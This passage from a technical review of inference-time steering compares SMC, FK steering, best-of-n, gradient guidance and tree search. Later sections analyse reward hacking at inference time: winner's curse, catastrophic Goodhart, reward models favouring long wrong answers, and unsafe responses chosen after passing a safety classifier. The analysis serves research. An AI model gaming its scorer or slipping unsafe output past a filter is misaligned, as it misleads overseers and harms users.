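| MDLM | Acceptability | Acceptable, % | 69.8 | 59.4 | 73.1 |

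FK steering beat best-of-n in all six comparisons when both used the same number of particles, but four steered particles beat best-of-8 in only two. The paper's claim that FK steering on SSD-LM outperforms best-of-n with twice as many particles is true for only one of the three scores. Best-of-8 does twice as much denoising as FK steering with four particles, but it calls the scoring model only eight times. On SSD-LM, FK steering calls it about 200 times, once for each of the four particles at 50 checkpoints. Which method uses less compute therefore depends on how much the scoring model uses, and a trigram model uses almost none.

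Singhal and colleagues also tried using the computation on a single output. Increasing SSD-LM's denoising steps from the usual 500 to 5,000 lowered its perplexity from 23.2 to 18.8. Four steered particles with 500 steps did better than that with each of the three scores.

Wang and colleagues also compared the methods on MDLM, with more particles and with GPT-2 perplexity as both the score and the evaluation measure. FK steering reached a perplexity of 43.1 with 16 particles, slightly better than best-of-48 at 44.1, and 36.7 with 48 particles. TRI-TSMC reached 29.8 with three rounds of 16 particles, but its score also rewarded grammatical acceptability. When FK steering used a similar mixed score, its perplexity fell to 31.1 and its acceptability rose from 0.39 to 0.71, against 0.73 for TRI-TSMC. Most of TRI-TSMC's advantage therefore came from its different score.

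A repeat of the test used perplexity from a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. FK steering with 48 particles reached a perplexity of 10.2, but some of its outputs were strings of word fragments and years. The paper's best-of-n results for this test match those for GPT-2 to three decimal places, so they are probably GPT-2 results and can't serve as a comparison.

The difference was much larger when the desired text was rare, as toxic text was for MDLM. With eight particles, a held-out classifier rated 48.3 per cent of MDLM's texts as toxic with FK steering and 10.8 per cent with best-of-n.

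### Mathematics with a language model

Earlier papers mostly compared average accuracy on mathematics problems. According to Golowich and colleagues, Puri et al. (2025) and Chatziveroglou (2025) found higher averages for SMC than for best-of-n. A method can have a higher average and still do worse on some problems, for example because resampling eliminates the only correct approach early.

Golowich and colleagues ran SMC and best-of-n 100 times each on every problem in MATH-500. Each SMC run used 32 particles, each best-of-n run used 32 independent solutions, and the same PRM chose the final answer for both. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-n on the vast majority of problems, and the pattern was similar on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. With 100 runs, the difference between two accuracies can have a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so small differences on single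 problems could easily be noise. The agreement across hundreds of problems is stronger evidence.

Both methods used the same PRM, so a better final scorer cannot explain the result. But the comparison matches only the number of particles, not the number of calls to the PRM, which is several times larger than the generator. SMC's extra ratings could therefore take more compute than generation. A program can reduce this compute by storing and reusing the PRM's computations for earlier steps.

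### Gradient guidance

Gradient guidance changes the denoising steps of a single output instead of choosing among several outputs. In a typical diffusion model, each step draws the next state x from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The ideal step would multiply this distribution by the value of each possible next state. Suppose that the logarithm of the value is λ times the intermediate score, and that near μ the score is close to a straight line with slope g. Leaving out constant factors, the product is

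exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) × exp(λgx) ∝ exp(−(x − μ − σ²λg)² / 2σ²).

This is a Gaussian with the same variance and a mean shifted by σ²λg. The program therefore computes the score's gradient g, adds the shift to the mean and samples as usual. With σ = 0.2, λ = 10 and g = 0.5, the mean moves by 0.2, or one standard deviation.

The approximation is poor when the score curves sharply within the range of a single step. If the score in this example peaks 0.05 beyond μ and then falls, the shift overshoots the peak by 0.15. The method also requires continuous states, so it can't be applied directly to models such as MDLM, whose states are discrete tokens. When the intermediate score is computed from the model's prediction of the finished image, the gradient must pass back through the denoising network as well as the scoring model, which makes each step slow.

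On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Singhal and colleagues found that guidance raised ImageReward from 0.19 to 0.67, while GenEval stayed at about 0.45. A guided image took 20 seconds, and an ordinary one took 2.4. FK steering with four particles and no gradients reached 0.90 on ImageReward and 0.54 on GenEval in 8.1 seconds. Best-of-4 also beat guidance on both measures, and generating its four images took 7.3 seconds. They report only one guidance setting for this model, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

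SMC can also use guided steps as its proposal and correct for them in the weights. This combination raised ImageReward to 1.29 and GenEval to 0.56, but it took 55 seconds. The paper doesn't compare it with FK steering without gradients given the same time, which would allow about 27 particles. Nearly all of the gain from adding gradients was in the score that supplied the gradients.

SSD-LM represents text with continuous numbers, so gradient guidance works on it too. Guidance toward toxic text raised the model's perplexity from 23.2 to 40.3. FK steering with eight particles raised it only to 23.9 and produced more toxic text according to the held-out classifier. Guidance moves an output away from what the base model would write, whereas FK steering can only select from what the base model produces when that model is the proposal.

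### Tree search

Tree search extends each partial output in several ways, scores the results and selects which ones to extend further. Reward-guided beam search keeps only the M highest-scoring partial outputs. If three partial outputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and M is 1, beam search always continues with the first. SMC at λ = 1 would continue with all three, in average proportions of 41, 37 and 22 per cent. Like SVDD, beam search carries no weights forward.

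Monte Carlo tree search can return to a branch it has left. In each round it starts from the beginning and chooses, at every branching point, the option with the highest value of

average result so far + c × √(log N / n).

N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of visits to that option, and c controls how much the search explores. After reaching a new partial output, the program completes or scores it and updates the averages along the path. Suppose c = 1 and N = 20. An option with an average of 0.6 after 15 visits gets 1.05, and one with an average of 0.5 after five visits gets 1.27, so the search tries the second option next. Each choice depends on earlier results, so the search is harder to run in parallel than SMC. Like beam search, this search looks for a single high-scoring output.

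In *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*, Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026) compared beam search, SMC and best-of-n, giving each nearly the same number of model calls. They used Dream-7B, a masked diffusion language model like MDLM, with 128 denoising steps. Their PRM predicts from a partly masked solution whether the final answer will be correct. It is an adapted copy of a Dream-sized model, so they count each rating as one model call, like a denoising step.

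Zhan and colleagues' beam search extends one partial solution in eight ways for 64 steps, keeps the highest-rated one, and repeats this until the solution is complete. That takes 8 × 128 denoising calls and 8 × 2 ratings, or 1,040 calls in total. Best-of-8 takes 1,032, because it rates each solution only once. It chooses its final solution with an outcome reward model (ORM), which they trained only on finished solutions. The table gives the results, in per cent, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset.

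| How the candidates were generated | Final judge | Problems with a correct candidate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | ORM | 81.1 | 75.1 |
| Independently | PRM | 81.1 | 42.8 |
| Beam search | PRM | 67.3 | 65.2 |
| SMC | PRM | 77.9 | 65.5 |

SMC's accuracy was 66.3 per cent when it returned the particle with the highest rating instead of taking a weighted vote. Independent sampling with the ORM was clearly better, but the two methods used different final judges. Zhan and colleagues did not run the ORM on SMC's candidates. When at least one independent candidate was correct, the ORM picked a correct one 93 per cent of the time. If it did equally well on SMC's candidates, SMC's accuracy would be about 72 per cent, so the difference in judges may account for most of the gap.

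When the PRM chose the final answer for both methods, SMC did far better than independent sampling. That comparison needs caution, because 42.8 per cent is no better than choosing a candidate at random. Yet Zhan and colleagues report that, in 88 per cent of problems with both correct and incorrect candidates, the PRM gave the correct ones higher ratings on average. They point out that a score can separate easy problems from hard ones without identifying the best solution to any of them. For example, a PRM that rates every solution to an easy problem 0.9 and every solution to a hard one 0.2 would look accurate overall but be useless for choosing between candidates.

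The results on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, separate the two effects better. The PRM reached 65.5 per cent when it chose among finished programs, slightly better than the ORM's 63.0 per cent. When the same PRM guided the beam search, it reached 50.9 per cent, so deciding early lowered accuracy by 14.6 points. On MATH, another set of competition problems, the PRM reached 20.8 per cent whether it chose among finished answers or guided the search, compared with 30.7 per cent for the ORM. Both tests used beam search, and SMC might have lost less accuracy because it keeps several candidates.

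### Why early ratings fail

Zhan and colleagues measured how often the PRM rates a partial solution that will end correctly higher than one that won't. Random ratings would do so 50 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, the figure was 77 per cent when less than a tenth of the solution was masked, but only 54 per cent when nearly all of it was.

Better labels hardly helped. The PRM had learned from the outcome of one completion per partial solution, so the researchers relabelled 10,000 training examples using eight new completions each. Accuracy changed by only 0.6 points. They also prove that this kind of ranking accuracy cannot exceed

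1/2 + √( I / (2 × π₀ × π₁) ).

I is the mutual information between the partial solution and the outcome, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The shares of wrong and correct outcomes are π₀ and π₁. If half the solutions are correct and I is 0.005 nats, no scorer can rank more than 60 per cent of the pairs correctly. Early in generation, many final answers are still possible, and a better PRM can't extract information that the text doesn't yet contain.

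Pruning at that stage is therefore risky. In stored runs, keeping only the top-rated candidate removed every path to a correct answer in 46 per cent of cases at the earliest stored state and 20 per cent at the last. Keeping four candidates reduced the risk to 10 per cent at the middle state and 6 per cent at the last. Rating more often also made the beam search worse. It scored 59.4 per cent with ratings every 16 steps and 66.5 per cent with ratings every 64 steps, even though rating every 16 steps used more model calls.

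More computation did not make up for beam search's early decisions. With 32 candidates, beam search scored 70.0 per cent, below best-of-8 with the ORM, while best-of-32 with the ORM scored 82.7 per cent. The ordering was the same when the methods were matched on running time instead of model calls. Sampling six independent solutions took about 126 seconds per problem and scored 72.4 per cent, whereas beam search with eight candidates took 156 seconds and scored 65.2 per cent.

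### When early scoring pays

A simple calculation shows how much the benefit of scoring during generation depends on the intermediate score and on how rare good outputs are. Suppose that one partial output in ten is promising halfway through generation, and that promising ones end well 20 per cent of the time while the others never do. Then 2 per cent of independent samples are good, and a set of eight includes at least one good output 15 per cent of the time.

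Suppose the program pauses halfway, recognises the promising candidates perfectly and fills all eight places with copies of them. At least one of the original eight is promising 57 per cent of the time, and in those cases the eight continuations include a good output 83 per cent of the time, so the overall success rate is 47 per cent. But if the score is random and so extreme that one arbitrary candidate fills all eight places, success falls to 8 per cent, about half the rate without any resampling.

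Scoring during generation helps much less when good outputs are common. If 60 per cent of partial outputs are promising and 80 per cent of those end well, at least one of eight independent samples will end well more than 99 per cent of the time. This fits the experiments with FK steering, where the advantage over best-of-n was large for toxic text, which MDLM rarely writes, and small for images, about half of which already match their prompts.

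Early scoring is safest when the partial output contains clear evidence, as it does for a rule about word length. A mathematics solution may not contain such evidence until late in generation. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend guiding late, keeping more than one candidate and leaving the final choice to a scorer trained on finished solutions. That scorer has to suit the task, since an ORM trained on GSM8K did not work well on MATH-500. SMC could follow all three recommendations by using a PRM at a few late checkpoints and an ORM at the end, but Zhan and colleagues did not test this combination.

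## Why do outputs exploit a score when the model never learns?

Even a scorer trained on finished outputs makes mistakes, and it makes them more often on steered outputs than on ordinary ones. In fine-tuning, scoring mistakes become more common because training raises the probability of whatever scored well, including outputs the scorer overrated. Steering never changes the weights, so the base model is exactly as likely to write an overrated text on its thousandth attempt as on its first, and the exploitation comes from choosing among the attempts by score.

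### The winner's curse

Suppose a model writes two answers of equal quality, and each score is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The errors average zero, but at least one score is too high three times out of four, so the higher score is 0.5 too high on average. With ten answers, the highest score is almost always 1 too high.

This is the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bid usually overestimates what the item is worth, as Khalaf and colleagues explain. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies experiments that compare several treatments, derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. Khattar and colleagues found in their robot experiments that the more candidate movements they generated, the more selection favoured those the verifier had overrated.

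A cut-off produces the same bias even when candidates aren't compared with each other. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change that makes a system worse by an amount e, where the measurement error is normal with a standard deviation of e. The program accepts the change only if it appears to help, which happens 16 per cent of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53e, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half of e.

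Unlike noisy measurements, reward models usually give the same text the same score every time, so scoring it again doesn't reduce the error. The only randomness is in which texts the base model writes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) illustrates the damage such a fixed error can do with a model that predicts the benefit of a treatment at levels between 0 and 1. The model is highly accurate on past data but recommends level 1, where the true benefit is zero. This can happen because the region where the model fails, which includes level 1, is so small that it hardly affects the average accuracy.

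Text generation has a similar problem. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that a reward model approximates true quality on typical responses but is unreliable on unusual ones, which can score well because of formatting or other surface patterns. Drawing more candidates produces more of these unusual responses. When they used best-of-n on GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at n = 512.

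### What the terms mean

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, credit the term "overoptimisation" to Gao and colleagues, who used it for optimisation that raises a proxy and lowers true quality. "Reward hacking" can mean the same thing, but researchers also use it for trained agents that find a loophole. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) therefore separates reward hacking during training, in which a model learns to score highly, from reward hacking during inference. "Verifier hacking" usually means the same problem when the score comes from a verifier, such as a PRM or a simulator. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, add "safety hacking" for unsafe outputs that pass a learned safety filter and are then selected for their high scores.

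Khalaf and colleagues formally define inference-time reward hacking. They consider a method with one setting, such as n in best-of-n, where raising the setting increases both the expected score and the KL divergence from the base model. Hacking occurs if there is a setting beyond which expected quality is always lower than at that setting. They call the largest such setting the hacking threshold. But once quality is falling steadily, every later setting also qualifies, so the definition makes sense only if the threshold is the smallest such setting, where quality peaks.

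*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses an older, stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues. Two reward functions are hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy to another can raise the average of one reward function and lower the average of the other. For best-of-n, any fall in quality between a smaller and a larger n counts, even if quality recovers as n increases further.

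### Disappointment without decline

Outputs can improve even when their scores overestimate their quality. Suppose an output's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. They contribute equally to the score's variance, so outputs with a score of s have an average quality of s/2.

Best-of-4 then has an expected score of 1.46 and an expected quality of 0.73. With 16 candidates the figures are 2.50 and 1.25, and with 100 they are 3.55 and 1.77. The score overstates quality by more at n = 100 than at n = 4, but the output is still much better. A score that measured quality perfectly would have given an expected quality of 2.51 at n = 100.

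For other variances, the real share of the gain is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* compares this rule to the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. If the error has nine times the variance of quality, only a tenth of the gain is real, but quality still rises with n. Large errors alone are therefore not enough to cause reward hacking, which also depends on where the errors fall.

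### One worthless output in a hundred

Suppose that 1 per cent of the base model's outputs are worthless but get the top score of 1. For the other 99 per cent, the score equals the quality, and both are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Best-of-n returns a worthless output whenever its candidates include one. The chance that they include none is 0.99ⁿ, and in that case the best of n evenly spread values averages n/(n + 1). The expected quality is therefore

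0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

| n | Chance of a worthless output | Expected score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.808 | 0.768 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.918 | 0.822 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.950 | 0.801 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.992 | 0.518 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.000 | 0.076 |

Quality peaks at n = 9 and n = 10, which tie at 0.822. Each extra draw improves the best honest candidate by less than the one before, but always has a 1 per cent chance of being worthless. After ten draws, the added risk outweighs the improvement. If the worthless share is ε instead of 1 per cent, the peak comes at about n = 1/√ε, so a flaw that affects one output in a million would start to lower quality at around n = 1,000.

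This score is excellent by the usual measures. It ranks 98 per cent of random pairs of outputs correctly, and its correlation with quality is 0.94. Wachi and colleagues make the same point about a safety filter followed by a reward model. If 1 per cent of outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe one, the final output is unsafe with probability 0.63 when there are 100 candidates and 0.99 when there are 500. They also prove that this can happen however small the average errors of both models are. Smaller flaws take more candidates to find.

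### How often can quality turn?

Khalaf and colleagues have a theorem about the shape of such curves. It replaces each score by its rank u among the base model's outputs, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If Q(u) is the average quality at rank u, the expected quality of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The theorem makes three assumptions. First, raising the setting always shifts probability from lower to higher ranks. In best-of-n, for example, rank 0.9 is 1.5ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as rank 0.6, a ratio that grows with n. Second, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the setting increases with rank. For best-of-n, this derivative is 1/n + log u, where u is the rank. Third, true quality is bounded and non-negative. These conditions also cover the tilted distribution as λ increases. Under them, expected quality either moves in one direction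 throughout or reverses exactly once, which leaves four regimes.

| Regime | Expected quality as selection gets stronger | A score that would cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout | Correct apart from independent normal errors |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Correct except for a few worthless outputs at the top |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Misleading for most outputs, correct for the very best |
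| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | Prefers worse outputs everywhere |

Khalaf and colleagues call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it does not show that hacking must occur, because monotonic improvement is one of the four outcomes it allows.

The assumptions also don't guarantee a single turning point. Suppose quality is 1 for ranks between 0.90 and 0.99 and again above 0.999, and 0 elsewhere. This function is bounded and non-negative, but expected quality rises from 0.09 at n = 1 to 0.73 at n = 25, falls to 0.30 at n = 250, and rises again to 0.99 at n = 5,000. The proof relies on a result about how often an average can change sign when the function being averaged stays fixed, but the function in the proof changes with n.

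The paper also offers a test that identifies the regime from the slope of Q at the lowest and highest ranks. This test misclassifies the 1 per cent example. Quality is zero throughout the top percentile, so its slope there is also zero, which the test counts as monotonic improvement.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that avoids the problem. It shows that V(n) has at most as many turning points as Q. When best-of-n goes from n candidates to n + 1, expected quality changes by the sum of the rises and falls in Q, each weighted by uⁿ(1 − u). That weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1), which moves toward the top ranks as n grows. This averaging can remove turning points but not add them. If Q has a single peak, so does V(n), and it is safe to stop at the first n where expected quality no longer improves. If Q has several peaks, stopping there could miss a better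 result at a larger n.

Testing best-of-n at one value of n also reveals little about larger values. Gui and colleagues show that a flaw affecting only the top-ranked fraction δ of answers has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. In public data with 32 answers per prompt, they rarely found declines, all of them in code generation. A flaw in the top 0.1 per cent of scores would barely have shown up with so few answers.

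### Which errors survive strong selection?

An extremely high score can come from high quality or from a large error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. Suppose quality is 0 (bad) or 1 (good) with equal probability, and the score is quality plus an independent error from one of three distributions. The normal distribution has variance 1. The Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, has scale 1. The Cauchy distribution has heavy tails, which fall more slowly than any exponential. The table gives the probability that an output with a given score is good.

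| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 50.5% |

If a score is quality plus error, and quality is 0 for a bad output and 1 for a good one, then a score of 10 requires an error of 10 from a bad output but only 9 from a good one. With normal errors, an error of 9 is more than 10,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the output is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, the ratio stays at 2.72 as the score rises, and quality levels off. With Cauchy errors, the ratio approaches 1 as the score rises, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues prove that these three outcomes hold generally for bounded quality and independent errors. With heavy-tailed errors, best-of-n eventually returns outputs no better than the base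 model's average, so if a smaller n did better, quality must later fall as n grows.

Quality can even fall below that average if errors are larger on bad outputs. If the errors are still normally distributed but have a standard deviation of 2 for bad outputs, an output with a score of 2 is good with probability 67 per cent. At a score of 4 the probability is 14 per cent, and at higher scores nearly every output is bad. In one simulation of this kind, Gui and colleagues found that quality declined even though the score ranked 82.8 per cent of pairs correctly. If reward models are least reliable on strange and mostly poor texts, as Yu and colleagues suggest, this may be the most realistic of these cases.

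### Why a limit on KL divergence may not help

A KL penalty or limit is supposed to keep outputs close to the base model, where the score is more reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that this safeguard can fail when the score has heavy tails, because the expected score can then rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero.

Kwa and colleagues' construction raises the probability of a few extreme outputs by a small amount. Suppose the chance that a base-model output scores above t is 1/t², so one output in a million scores above 1,000. Raising the probability of those outputs to 1 per cent adds about 20 to the average score, with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.08 nats. With t = 1,000,000, raising the probability to only one in 100,000 also adds about 20, and the divergence is 0.00015 nats. Nearly all outputs are then the same as before, so if the extreme scores come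 from errors, average quality hardly changes. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

With such a score, the tilted distribution doesn't exist at any λ above zero, because the exponential grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so the normalising constant Z is infinite. A real language model can write only finitely many texts because their length is limited, so Z is finite, but a few texts with extreme scores could still account for most of it.

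Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out exploits that need less divergence.

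Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty keeps raising quality, without limit if quality is unbounded. Yet Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation in practice. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors there were not independent of quality, so the outputs with the largest errors were also worse.

A KL limit can fail even without heavy tails. In the 1 per cent example, where no score exceeds 1, making half of all outputs worthless takes a KL divergence of 1.6 nats, and making all of them worthless takes 4.6. A limit below 1.6 nats would keep the worthless share under half, but a limit of 10 nats, about as far as Gao and colleagues took best-of-n, would allow every output to be worthless.

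### Errors in partial scores and errors in the final score

In SMC, errors in the intermediate scores cancel as the number of particles N grows. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that the gap between the average output distribution and the target is at most proportional to 1/N. Errors in the final score remain however large N is, because that score defines the target. Golowich and colleagues exclude these errors from their theory by assuming that the estimated value equals the true reward on every finished output.

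The 1 per cent example shows the effect of an error in the final score. At λ = 10, the tilted distribution gives the worthless outputs a probability of 9.2 per cent, and the average quality is 0.82. SMC with one particle samples from the base model, so 1 per cent of its outputs are worthless and the average quality is 0.495. Adding particles moves both figures toward those of the tilted distribution. Worthless outputs become about nine times as common, but the others improve enough to raise the average quality.

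At λ = 100, half the outputs from the tilted distribution are worthless, and their average quality is 0.49, slightly below the base model's. Importance sampling with ten draws gives an average of about 0.83, because ten draws rarely include a worthless output. With unlimited draws, the average falls to 0.49. The small sample gives better outputs because it approximates the target poorly. More draws bring the sampler closer to its target, but whether that raises or lowers quality depends on λ.

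The two kinds of error are also detected differently. If only the intermediate scores are wrong, a bad run tends to end with a low final score, so a program can detect the failure from that score. If the final score is wrong, a bad output can score perfectly, and detecting it requires an independent measure of quality.

### Where the cancellation fails

The cancellation changes each particle's share of the total weight, so it works only if the particles differ. Suppose an intermediate score overrates one of four equally good partial outputs by a factor of 50. That particle gets 94 per cent of the weight, and if four survivors are drawn independently, there is a 79 per cent chance that all of them are copies of it. The next potential then divides every copy's weight by the same factor of 50, which leaves their shares unchanged.

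Greedy selection, the default in SVDD, does not correct a bad choice later. Suppose 1 per cent of the candidates at any step get a falsely high value that beats all the others. With ten candidates per step, SVDD picks a falsely rated one about 10 per cent of the time. Over 20 steps, the chance that this happens at least once is 87 per cent. The winner's curse applies at every step, and each choice determines which candidates can appear next.

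Methods that learn from their own earlier outputs have a related weakness. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes one that keeps high-scoring answers in the prompt while the model writes new ones. The paper warns that if the score is wrong, answers that exploit it will stay in the prompt and lead the model to write more like them, but it does not measure this effect.

An SMC run already selects for high scores, so picking the highest-scoring particle at the end selects for them a second time. In the 1 per cent example at λ = 10, four independent draws from the tilted distribution include a worthless output 32 per cent of the time, and picking the highest score then returns it. Best-of-4 from the base model returns one 4 per cent of the time. Particles that share ancestors aren't independent, so the figure for a real run would differ, but the second selection still favours the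 same errors as the first.

In mathematics, a PRM often guides the search and also chooses the final answer. Its rating of the finished solution then replaces the final score, so its errors become part of the target. That rating is also a weak check on the earlier ones, because a PRM that misses a false step halfway through a solution will probably miss it again when it reads the whole solution. A separate final scorer can catch such mistakes only if it doesn't share them. Gui and colleagues cite tests in which PRMs kept giving high ratings to reasoning steps that were fluent but corrupted. Giannone and colleagues found that PRM ratings were overconfident, and that a weaker PRM was more so.

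## What has exploitation looked like in experiments?

Mathematics problems are a good test of a flawed score because a program can check the chosen answer against the known one. Yu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, write up to 512 answers to each question, and a small reward model called OASST picked which one to return. They measured true quality as the share of returned answers that were correct. They tested two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500, as well as BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical questions.

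| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Accuracy on GSM8K also fell at large n with two other reward models of similar size. With 512 candidates, best-of-n moves at most 5.2 nats from the base model, about half as far as Gao and colleagues went.

In one GSM8K question, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct answer, the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, is 100 pounds. Of 1,000 answers, the one the reward model scored highest worked through the problem in numbered steps but halved David's laundry instead of Sarah's, and arrived at 50. A short, correct answer to another question ranked 976th out of 1,000. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reward model favours long, detailed answers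 whether or not they are right.

The laundry answer also didn't put its final number after the required marker, whereas the short answer did. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from formatting rather than bad reasoning. This seems especially likely on BigBench-Hard, where many questions are multiple-choice, so guessing should get more than 1.7 per cent right. A wrongly formatted answer is still a failure if the user specified a format, but it is a different failure from a wrong calculation.

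A scorer trained for the task may be harder to exploit. Zhan and colleagues trained an outcome reward model on GSM8K, and accuracy with it was still rising at 32 candidates. That was the most they tested, so accuracy could still decline at several hundred.

### Unsafe answers that pass a filter

Many services check a model's answers with a safety classifier before choosing the best one. Wachi and colleagues tested this arrangement on 714 prompts written to elicit harmful text. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 responses to each prompt. The safety classifier Llama Guard discarded every response it rated below 0.95 for safety, and the reward model Beaver picked the highest-scoring response from the rest. A different classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, then judged whether the chosen response was safe.

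According to HarmBench, 9.1 per cent of the responses that passed the filter were unsafe with one candidate, and 13.4 per cent of the chosen responses were unsafe with 256. Picking at random from the responses that passed did not produce this increase, so the reward model must have caused it.

Wachi and colleagues confirmed this by separating two ways in which an unsafe response can be chosen. With 256 candidates, all the responses that passed the filter were unsafe in 1.6 per cent of cases. In another 11.7 per cent, safe responses were available but an unsafe one scored higher. As the number of candidates grew, the first kind of case became rarer and the second more common. The average reward-model score also rose, while ratings from GPT-5 mini, which penalised unsafe and unhelpful responses, fell.

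The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same responses and filter. The share of unsafe choices now fell from 9.1 to 6.8 per cent as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256. More computation therefore made the system less safe with Beaver but safer with Skywork. The filter made the same mistakes in both cases, so testing it alone would not have revealed the difference.

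These percentages count disagreements between two safety classifiers, and HarmBench can also be wrong. If it labels a harmless style of answer as unsafe and Beaver scores that style highly, the percentages will rise with n even though no harmful text reaches the user. The GPT-5 mini ratings make this less likely to be the whole explanation.

### Repetition that looks like confidence

A program can also work without a reward model by choosing the answer in which the base model is most confident. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what this selects, using 16 solutions per question from each of nine models on six benchmarks. It measured confidence as the average probability of the least likely tenth of a solution's tokens, because most of the other tokens are easy to predict whether the reasoning is good or bad.

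For each model and benchmark, the researchers pooled all the solutions and compared the most confident half with smaller groups, down to the most confident 10 per cent. GPT-4o-mini was given the correct answer and graded each solution's reasoning for logical consistency, coherence, usefulness and factual accuracy. The researchers converted its grades to a 0–100 scale. Its marks were within one point of human graders' marks on a five-point scale 78 per cent of the time.

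With Phi-4-Reasoning, the average grade fell from 81.5 in the most confident half of solutions to 69.7 in the most confident tenth, while accuracy barely changed, from 80.8 to 79.3 per cent. Many of the most confident solutions reached the right answer in a few lines and then kept repeating themselves. One of them, about how long three wolves howl, got full marks for factual accuracy and 2 out of 5 for everything else.

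Repetition can raise this kind of confidence score without improving the solution. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens. The least likely 20 have an average probability of 0.3, and the others each have a probability of 0.95. The score is the average probability of the least likely tenth of the tokens, so it is 0.3. The model then repeats itself for another 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. The least likely tenth is now 40 tokens, the original 20 and another 20 with a probability of 0.95, so the score rises to 0.625.

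Selecting for confidence did not always hurt. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average grade rose from 85.7 to 88.5 as the selection became stricter. For Gemma-7B, accuracy fell from 24.7 per cent in the most confident half to 15.1 per cent in the most confident tenth. Pathak and colleagues pooled solutions across questions, so stricter selection also changed which questions were included. Some of these changes may therefore reflect harder or easier questions rather than better or worse choices among solutions to the same question.

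Process reward models (PRMs) might reward repetition for a different reason. A step that restates a correct result is correct, so a PRM that scores each step separately may give it a high score, while an attempt at the next difficult step may get a low one. In SMC, resampling would then copy the particles that are making no progress.

Pathak and colleagues compared a PRM's ratings with GPT-4o-mini's grades and found a rank correlation of only 0.15 across all solutions, rising to 0.78 among the most confident ones. The PRM and the grader often disagreed about which reasoning was good, but we can't tell from a correlation whether repetition was the reason. In the AIME experiments by Giannone and colleagues, particle filtering with a PRM instead tended to settle on short solutions.

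### Images that become too alike

In a diffusion model that adds no noise after the start, the starting noise fully determines the image. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, used this to turn steering into a search for good starting noise. Their first experiments used SiT-XL, a model that draws a requested ImageNet class. They compared three ways to search:

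- Random search is best-of-n with independently drawn noise patterns.
- Zero-order search starts from one noise pattern and tries several small variations of it. The variation that gives the best image becomes the new starting point, and the process repeats.
- Search over paths keeps several partly denoised images. It makes copies of each, adds different fresh noise to every copy, and denoises them to a slightly cleaner state than before. It then scores the model's guesses at the finished images and keeps the best few.

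The scores came from CLIP and DINO, two image-recognition models that rated how clearly each image showed the requested class. The researchers measured the results with the Inception Score, which depends on how confidently another classifier recognises the images, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a whole set of generated images with real ones. FID therefore gets worse when the generated images are too similar to one another.

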